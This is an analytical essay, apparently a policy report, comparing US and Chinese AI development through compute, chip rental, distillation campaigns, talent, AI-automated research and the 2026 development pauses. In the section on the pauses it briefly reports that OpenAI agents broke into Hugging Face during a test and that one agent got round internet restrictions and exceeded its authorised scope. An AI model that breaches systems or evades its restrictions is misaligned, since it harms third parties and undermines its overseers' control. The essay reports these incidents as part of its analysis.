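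ServerNews limits the 16 to 1 ratio to compute for training, which is more plausible than treating it, as 80,000 Hours does, as America's advantage in AI computing power generally. A general advantage of that size would give the US about 74 million H100s (16 times 4.6 million), far more than the 43 million calculated above.

The study cited by Anthropic assumes a change of policy, so its result isn't directly comparable with Wang's figure. The 50 to 1 ratio measures a year's production. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the Institute for Progress's 2026 estimates of 6.89 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's B300 for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1. China holds far more compute than one would expect from these production figures, mainly because many of the chips it uses are American.

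### China's supply without rental and smuggling

The Institute for Progress's shares for rental (nearly a quarter) and smuggling (a fifth), reported by Hindustan Times, change Wang's ratio as follows:

- without rental: 7 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 9.3
- without rental or smuggled chips: 7 ÷ (1 − 0.25 − 0.20) ≈ 12.7

The advantage would therefore rise from 7:1 to about 9:1 or 13:1, assuming that Wang counted rented chips as Chinese and that the American total stays the same. However, 80,000 Hours expects American customers to buy most of the chips that China loses. If they took over all the rented ones, the 9:1 ratio would become about 9.7:1 (7.25 ÷ 0.75).

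Better enforcement cannot bring the ratio to 13 to 1 soon, because the smuggled chips are already in China. It mainly affects how fast China's total grows. The Institute for Progress was still urging Washington to restrict rental when it forecast that China's total would rise to 8.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and its rented compute from 1 million to 2.8 million. Without rental, China would have about 6 million, a third less than forecast but still 30% more than it had in 2026. Huawei now says that its Ascend 960DT will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. That could add to China's total, but it would not ease the memory shortage.

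Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's total excludes rented chips and stops at the end of 2025. Adding Zakaria's figure for rented chips lowers the smuggled share to between a fifth and a quarter, which is closer to the institute's estimate.

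Rental matters more for training than for Chinese computing as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In ChinaTalk's model, every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the new US rule blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay to Chinese models would probably be shorter, because followers can make up for some missing compute by learning from the leader.

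Chinese developers now appear able to use distant rented chips for large training runs, which Zakaria doubted in April. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones. Developers can work around the distance. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, 15 in each suitcase, to use about 300 rented servers, according to 80,000 Hours.

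### One Chinese project or many developers

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail the United States by only three to six months through 2028, despite America's fivefold advantage in compute, because neither country puts all its chips into one project. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute, begins pooling its chips in 2026 and soon devotes 10% of the world's compute to a single national project. The leading American developer's share grows to 15 to 20%.

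- national totals: 75 ÷ 15 = 5
- leading projects: 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, up to 20 ÷ 10 = 2

The ratio between leading projects can be turned into months. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If the leader keeps to that pace and its rival has R times less compute, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

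lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln 4.1

| Compute ratio (R) | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 16.5 |

Ratios of 1.5 and 2 give almost exactly AI Futures Project's three to six months. Doubling the compute advantage adds only about six months to the lead, whatever the starting point. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same reasoning. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a country can give up a large share of its chips and fall behind by less than one might expect. Because the formula assumes that both sides use equally good methods and that the follower learns nothing from the leader, it gives a much longer lag for national totals than testers measure.

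There is no public sign of the national project. Beijing has taken steps towards pooling computing power. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network intended to combine public and private data centres, but also finds that China allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently and that private firms drive most of the progress. According to official figures in Global Times, the national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025 and could schedule work on 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the country's AI computing power, whereas AI Futures Project's scenario requires two-thirds. The platform is also meant to serve the wider economy, scientific research and government, and spare capacity across many sites cannot replace one large training cluster.

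China's large data centres are multiplying. It had 42 big AI clusters at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 there were 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. (The two counts may use different definitions.) Ownership is divided as well. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* gives estimates by SemiAnalysis of how much of China's data-centre capacity, now over 24 gigawatts, the largest companies will hold at the end of 2026:

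| Company | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | 3.9 |
| Tencent | 2.4 |
| Baidu | 1.1 |
| Huawei | 1.0 |

ByteDance therefore has a little over a fifth of the gigawatts. If it had the same share of China's AI chips, it would hold about 3.3% of world compute on AI Futures Project's numbers, and the leading American developer would have 4.5 to 6 times as much. Gigawatts are a rough proxy for AI chips, because they include ordinary servers and leave out chips that ByteDance rents abroad. Still, ByteDance probably has more compute than any other Chinese developer, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models get more attention, have much less.

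For a national project, Beijing would also have to take chips from companies that need them to serve customers, then make Nvidia, Huawei and other hardware work together in one training run. China could do this in an emergency, and might do it secretly. But the AI Futures Project expected centralisation to start in 2026 and be nearly complete by 2027, and China is so far well behind that schedule.

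The leading American developer's share of compute is uncertain too. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would be about 6% of the world's stock. Anthropic topped the Intelligence Index in November 2026, although Google has probably had more chips throughout. A Chinese project with 10% of world compute would have had more than Anthropic, but less than Google if Google still had 15%. AI Futures Project accepts that China could take the lead by concentrating its compute better than the United States does. Forecasters should therefore watch for signs of pooling at least as closely as they watch the ratio of national totals.

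### Capital and revenue

According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $35 billion on capital investment in 2024 and over $50 billion in 2025, and will spend about $100 billion in 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion, up 77% on 2025. The American companies are spending about seven times as much as the Chinese companies, although the Chinese companies' budgets are growing somewhat faster.

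AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At that premium, US companies that spend seven times as much get about 11 times as much new compute. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs found that Chinese-made chips cost two to four times as much per unit of compute as imported ones, according to World Journal. The premium will therefore rise as Chinese companies buy more domestic chips, and the compute gap can widen even while Chinese budgets catch up. These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending, because they include ordinary cloud equipment and because ByteDance leases nearly all its data centres instead of building them.

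Revenue limits the specialist developers more than the conglomerates. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give models away. Specialists such as Moonshot therefore depend on investors, and staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion in hardware. That is twice what the four Chinese conglomerates will spend on everything in 2026. The state could help, but the AI start-up fund that RAND describes has only $8.2 billion.

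### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity is enormous and still growing. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The supercomputer projected for 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. That is less than 2% of what China added in one year and a sixth of what the United States added. (Both figures count wind and solar plants at their peak output, so the power reliably available is lower.)

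Through 2028, however, China will probably run out of chips well before it runs out of power. On SemiAnalysis's figures, the United States will have about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, a little over twice as much as China. Its advantage in computing power is several times larger than its advantage in capacity because its chips are better. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips deliver 10 to 30% as much computing power per watt as imported chips, so a cluster that would draw one gigawatt with imported chips would draw between three and ten with domestic ones. Goldman also found that Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were both scarce.

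American developers, by contrast, can buy the best chips but have to find enough power to run them. According to SAN, the International Energy Agency expects US data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts and 9% of national demand. Wang thinks the United States has not matched China's ability to keep every data centre supplied. AI Futures Project still expects American companies to find enough power through 2027 and 2028, because a company needs electricity only for the chips it has managed to buy. Local shortages could delay particular American clusters. AI Futures Project concedes that if the decisive period comes in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, with plenty of power and perhaps enough chips of its own to use it.

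## Distillation, published methods and researchers

China's sevenfold disadvantage in computing power alone would put it about 16 months behind the United States, but most general estimates for 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. Followers can make up the difference by training on the answers of stronger models, reading what others publish, hiring people who have already done the work, and developing more efficient methods of their own. Most of these approaches depend on someone else having gone first, so they help a developer stay close to the leader more than they help it take the lead.

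### What distillation saves

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the recorded answers of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used technique, which leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

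Distillation saves money and compute mainly in post-training, when a model needs good examples of how to fix a program or carry out a long task with tools. Paying people to write these examples is expensive, and having the model find them by trial and error uses a lot of compute because most attempts at a hard task fail. A strong teacher model supplies them ready-made. A student model can learn more from the teacher's reasoning steps than from its final answers, so American developers now hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning.

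Developers can also use a teacher model for other parts of post-training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai used Claude to grade its models' outputs, filter training data and write new tasks. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture. That is closer to ordinary use of an AI assistant than to distillation, and it could help with pretraining too.

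Distillation does not replace pretraining. Anthropic has counted about 190 million exchanges that it attributes to Chinese developers. If each contained 1,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), they would total 190 billion tokens, whereas a large pretraining run uses more than ten trillion. Distillation also requires a capable base model, because a weak one cannot learn much from difficult examples.

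A developer can distill only from models it can access. Anthropic says all the distillation campaigns it found targeted generally available models, and that it saw no attempts against its restricted Mythos models. A developer that relies on distillation therefore has to wait for a rival's release, then collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. It may still beat the rival's model at particular tasks by adding its own training, but it can't use distillation to gain a skill that no available model has.

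### The evidence on distillation

Anthropic's counts have risen steeply. In February 2026 it reported 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. In June it told two senators that Alibaba alone had made 28.8 million since April, according to Tom's Hardware. Its September report named seven Chinese developers and gave these figures for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Average per day |
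|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who distilled most intensively. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

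An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, test scores obtained through those companies' services could partly reflect Claude's abilities, though this would not affect scores from downloaded weights.

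OpenAI's evidence is thinner. In February it told the House China committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but was unsure whether all the operators were a single actor. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those requests can't explain how good K3 was at launch.

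On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because a large volume of requests shows that the developers wanted the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

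In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed more specifically that Moonshot had tried to steal capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's later account of Moonshot's activity mentions the Opus models but not Fable. Fable 5 had also been on general sale for only five weeks when Moonshot released K3, so Moonshot had little time to learn from it.

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation. This claim is about the source of the gains, so it could be true even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers. Beijing calls the American accusations unfounded.

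Little of this has independent support. Outside researchers showed that hidden reasoning could be recovered from several American companies' services, a weakness the companies have since fixed, but they did not show that any particular company had exploited it. They also saw suggestive signs in some open-weight models, though one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that "there's no proof". The attributions and counts rest on logs that only the American companies hold, and those companies compete with the developers they accuse.

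The most telling outside evidence comes from unnamed people who told Reuters that American safeguards had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, which would make little sense if neither company relied on distillation. One added that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to The Business Times. Large-scale distillation therefore probably took place, but it is unknown by how many months it shortened China's lag.

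### What happens when distillation is blocked

The three agencies advised American developers to improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. Sharing matters because a distiller blocked by one company can turn to a rival's similar model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai stopped trying to learn hacking skills from Fable after safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to models it considered less protected. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers, and his July follow-up was titled *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The reports of slower development in November suggest that he was somewhat too pessimistic, although they come from very few people.

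Kyle Chan argues that blocking distillation slows post-training soon, while losing compute slows pretraining later. The timing differs because intermediate and flagship releases need different inputs. A developer can make an intermediate release by giving an existing base model more post-training, which takes relatively little compute but needs new examples, so a shortage of examples affects the next few releases. A new flagship usually needs a new base model, so a developer that loses its rented chips this winter may not feel the full effect until its next large pretraining run.

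In practice the two overlap. Flagships also go through post-training, so safeguards could contribute to the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Developers keep the exchanges with Claude they have already collected, but these lose value as American models improve, because they reflect what Claude could do in the spring and summer of 2026.

Compute can partly substitute for distillation, because a developer that can't copy good examples from another model can generate its own by trial and error. Moonshot would find this much harder if it also lost its rented chips. Blocking both distillation and chip rental could therefore slow a developer by more than the sum of the separate effects.

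### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to control access to running models directly. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The shutdown was temporary, and Fable was on general sale again by September.

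The directive's stated concern was cybersecurity, not distillation. It also did little to protect the models that Anthropic said Chinese developers were mostly copying, because those were from its less advanced Opus line. Later that month, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls still did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at the University of Surrey, object that the directive showed allies they could lose access to American AI within days. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a control meant to protect an American advantage could win them customers. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that regulators focus too much on who may use a model and too little on how companies deploy and contain it.

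A licence requirement would also do little against determined distillers. Anthropic had already barred Chinese developers from using Claude, but it says they gained access anyway. A legal ban could raise the penalties, but the company would still have to identify its customers. Restricting a model to verified customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is more effective but gives up most of the model's potential revenue.

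### Published research and open weights

Once published research shows that a design works, other developers can skip most of the search that led to it, including the failed experiments. This helps most in pretraining, where a single mistake can waste months of computing. AI Futures Project argues that methods leak so readily that no leading company stays far ahead on them. Competitors read papers and the technical notes released with models, and they learn more by using the models. However, a leading company can keep its newest methods secret for a while, and it can read its followers' papers too.

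A developer who builds on open weights can avoid the whole cost of pretraining. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 models that others had built from them. The best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones in every size class. But the advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so adapting someone else's weights works less well for reaching the frontier than for building a good specialised model. The data end in March 2025, well before the current generation of Chinese models.

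The Chinese government has encouraged this approach. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 supported open-source communities, and a 2025 policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot later became more open too. Publishing lets Chinese companies build on one another's work when none of them has enough chips to try everything. It also attracts outside developers, who find faults and improve the models.

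American open-weight models can do little to help China's leading developers overtake their American rivals, because most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Publishing models suits a follower better than a leader, which has more to lose by giving its best model away. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in withholding their flagship models, they will lose some of the benefit of sharing.

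### Researchers

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. This can save time at every stage, especially in pretraining, where few people have worked on the largest runs. Knowledge of a former employer's methods soon goes out of date, so hiring mostly helps a company catch up. But good researchers can also have original ideas, so hiring them is a more plausible way to overtake a competitor than distillation is.

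The best-known figures on where leading AI researchers work date from 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. These figures show a rapid shift towards China, but they don't show where the best researchers work in 2026.

The AI Futures Project accepts for the sake of argument that China might eventually have two to four times America's talent, but thinks this would barely matter. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. In the group's model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster.

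The group's own numbers make talent look more important than that. If the speed of progress rises with a constant power of talent, then

25 = 1,000^0.47

and two to four times the talent would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times faster. A shortage of compute could still outweigh this. Suppose that doubling both talent and compute doubles the speed of progress, which makes the power for compute 0.53. A country with a fifth of the compute would then be 5^0.53, or about 2.4 times, slower. With the extra talent, it would progress at 60 to 80% of its rival's speed. (This is a simple illustration, not the group's own calculation.) Talent would reduce China's disadvantage considerably but not remove it.

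### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Many commentators believe that export controls forced Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. Efficient methods reduce the compute needed for both pretraining and inference. Doubling what each chip achieves has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so it would shorten the lag by about six months. That reduction lasts only while the leader doesn't use the same method.

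Jin and colleagues looked for signs that Chinese developers had responded to American policy. They examined how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, forked projects (copied them into their own accounts) around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. After the events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 per project among those classed as American.

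The study identified developers' countries only by the time of day. It counted activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub records activity in universal time, so if the researchers used those times unchanged, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and part of the American morning. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, within the five weeks the study covers after the last event, so some of the extra forking may have been a response to V3 rather than to the controls.

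The same study found that Chinese research on compute efficiency, identified by search terms that included "distillation", grew relative to American research after October 2022. But the study compared numbers of papers, and China's overall output of AI papers was rising quickly, so Chinese researchers may not have given efficiency a larger share of their effort. The study presents its results as associations, not as proof that the controls caused the change, and neither forks nor papers measure how efficiently anyone trained a model.

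Developers' own results are more direct but hard to check. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. Early reports put the training cost at $6 million, but AI Futures Project objects that the real figure was probably closer to $1.6 billion. The smaller figure covers one training run, while the larger is an estimate of the company's spending on servers. DeepSeek may well have trained V3 cheaply, but it needed a large stock of chips to develop the methods that made this possible.

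AI Futures Project also says that American models released around the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price. Just Security adds that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", because Chinese developers had also used distillation. A low training bill can leave out what an American company paid to develop the teacher model.

A shortage of compute has probably led Chinese developers to work harder on efficiency, but there is no good evidence that it made them more efficient than their American rivals. American companies are also short of compute, but they have more than Chinese developers do for testing new methods. When a Chinese developer publishes a more efficient method, American companies can use it on many more chips.

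## AI-assisted research and decisions to slow down

Chip supply changes over years, but the gap between US and Chinese AI could change within months. AI models now do part of the research that produces the next models, which could let the leader pull away. Developers could also choose to slow down, and a follower could then catch up.

### When feedback makes a lead grow

Suppose two developers each build three new generations of models, and each generation speeds up work on the next. The leader needs 12 months for the first, eight for the second and five for the third. The follower starts six months later and learns nothing from the leader.

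| Finishing date | Leader | Follower with equal compute | Follower working at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | month 12 | month 18 | month 30 |
| Second generation | month 20 | month 26 | month 46 |
| Third generation | month 25 | month 31 | month 56 |
| Lag at the end | | 6 months | 31 months |

With equal compute, the follower repeats the leader's history six months late, and its lag stays at six months. The gap in capability still more than doubles, from half a generation in month 12 to a little over one in month 25, because six months now contain more progress. The lag in months changes by a simple rule:

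new lag = old lag + (follower's time for a generation − leader's time for it)

So feedback alone doesn't lengthen the lag. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer to make the same progress, for example because it has fewer chips. Under the rough assumption used earlier for talent and compute, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would progress at about half the leader's speed.

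Feedback also makes chips more valuable, because a company with more of them can run more AI researchers. On the same assumption, five times the compute makes research about 2.4 times faster if people do the work. If AI does all of it, the added chips also provide five times the labour, so research goes five times faster. Anthropic similarly argues, without giving numbers, that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that this cycle speeds up as models do more of the research.

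In AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold larger workforce speeds progress up only 25 times, because AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Even with that limit, a short lead could be dangerous, because a developer that reached this speed six months before its rival and kept it up would make as much progress in those six months as in more than 12 years at the old pace.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

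Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when progress would keep accelerating without any more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They use A for algorithmic efficiency (the less compute a given level of capability requires, the higher A is), Ȧ for the rate at which A improves, and C for the capability of the models. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

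ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In other industries its value is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product represents the AI loop, in which better algorithms produce better models, and better models find improvements faster. With both effects combined, a 1% gain in efficiency has to raise the rate of new gains by more than 1%. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee that, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the models improve.

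Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop between AI capabilities and research productivity would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If the frontier gains 14 points in a year, productivity rises 3.3-fold at 9% per point and sevenfold at 15%. The loop therefore looks well short of sustaining itself, but the estimate is rough and the gain per point has been rising. Shortages of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could also weaken the loop later.

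### What American developers report

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that people had intervened in more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's next goal is a full AI researcher by March 2028. Claims about who does the work are weak evidence of how much faster a company's research progresses overall. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish, automating the rest of their work saves little time.

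METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has better evidence from 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's wider range, which allows for problems with the measure itself, is 1.3 to 3 times.

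METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It very tentatively attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of this came from models assisting people, and little from fully autonomous work. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight. The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

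Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling of pace also doesn't show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. In September the company had found no sustained doubling, and on 9 November it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers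 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July.

The Chinese lag had not grown by July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind. That would still be consistent with Anthropic having moved nearly twice as fast since October 2025, because K3 only matched American models from February, four months into the acceleration. Matching the American models of November 2026 would be harder. If all the leading American developers sped up like Anthropic and Moonshot kept to the old pace, Moonshot would need about 17 months to make the progress that American developers made in the nine months from February to November. It would match the November models in December 2027, with a lag of 13 months. This is close to a worst case for China, because it assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing from AI assistance or from American models.

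### What is known about Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers almost certainly gain something from both, but there seems to be no measurement comparable to METR's from inside any of them. The most specific evidence is Anthropic's allegation that Z.ai and Alibaba used Claude in their own research and training. If this is true, part of the feedback loop in Chinese AI development has depended on an American model. Cutting off Chinese access to Claude would then slow research directly, as well as remove a source of training examples.

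Chinese developers can also use their own models, which are close to the frontier in some kinds of coding. But their disadvantage in research tools may be larger than the gap between publicly released models, because the models behind Anthropic's latest gains are available only inside the company.

Methods for using AI in research could leak, as other methods have. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If a follower could copy the main techniques from a few pages, the part of the lead that comes from these methods depends heavily on secrecy.

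### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI made the first large pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July. It stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent got round the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed public access to a new model by weeks.

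On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but that Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards, not to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

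Amodei wants a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Regulators could also block training or deployment above set capability thresholds if safety had not kept pace. He also wants controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

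### How a pause changes a lead

Define the lead as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. For a follower that advances on its own, a pause simply uses up the lead:

lead after the pause = lead before − length of the pause

A follower that depends on the leader's outputs behaves differently. It keeps catching up while it works through the models already released, then has to wait for the next one. With an initial lead of six months:

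| Length of pause | Lead over an independent follower | Lead over a dependent follower | Dependent follower's lag behind the leader's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | none | none | 6 months |
| 9 months | follower is 3 months ahead | none | 6 months |

Chinese developers are probably between the two. They depend partly on American models, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also do original research and would continue it if American releases stopped. A follower that works at a third of its usual speed when unaided would be one month ahead after the nine-month pause, which is much less alarming than being three months ahead.

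The table treats the United States as one developer. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and that the gap with China is generally six to 12 months. If Anthropic alone stops for six weeks, its American rivals keep going and the national lead hardly changes. Anthropic can also keep improving existing models while it delays pretraining, so the table overstates how much progress it would lose.

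A leader that was moving faster than its follower can also make up lost time. If it moves 1.9 times as fast, it gains 0.9 months on the follower each month. It would recover a six-week loss in under seven weeks if the follower neither sped up nor copied its methods.

Unlike stopping research, postponing a release doesn't shrink a developer's real lead over an independent follower, as long as the developer keeps improving the model internally. The publicly measured lag may still shrink. If the follower relies on distillation, withholding the model can widen the lead, because the follower can't train on its outputs.

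Waiting periods delay research less than full pauses, because research continues with the older model. If a new model made research 20% faster than its predecessor (an illustrative figure), waiting 90 days to use it would lose 18 days of progress, and waiting 14 days would lose about three. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would lose 90 days of progress, so Amodei's proposal would slow research most just when the feedback became dangerous.

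### The US-China dialogue

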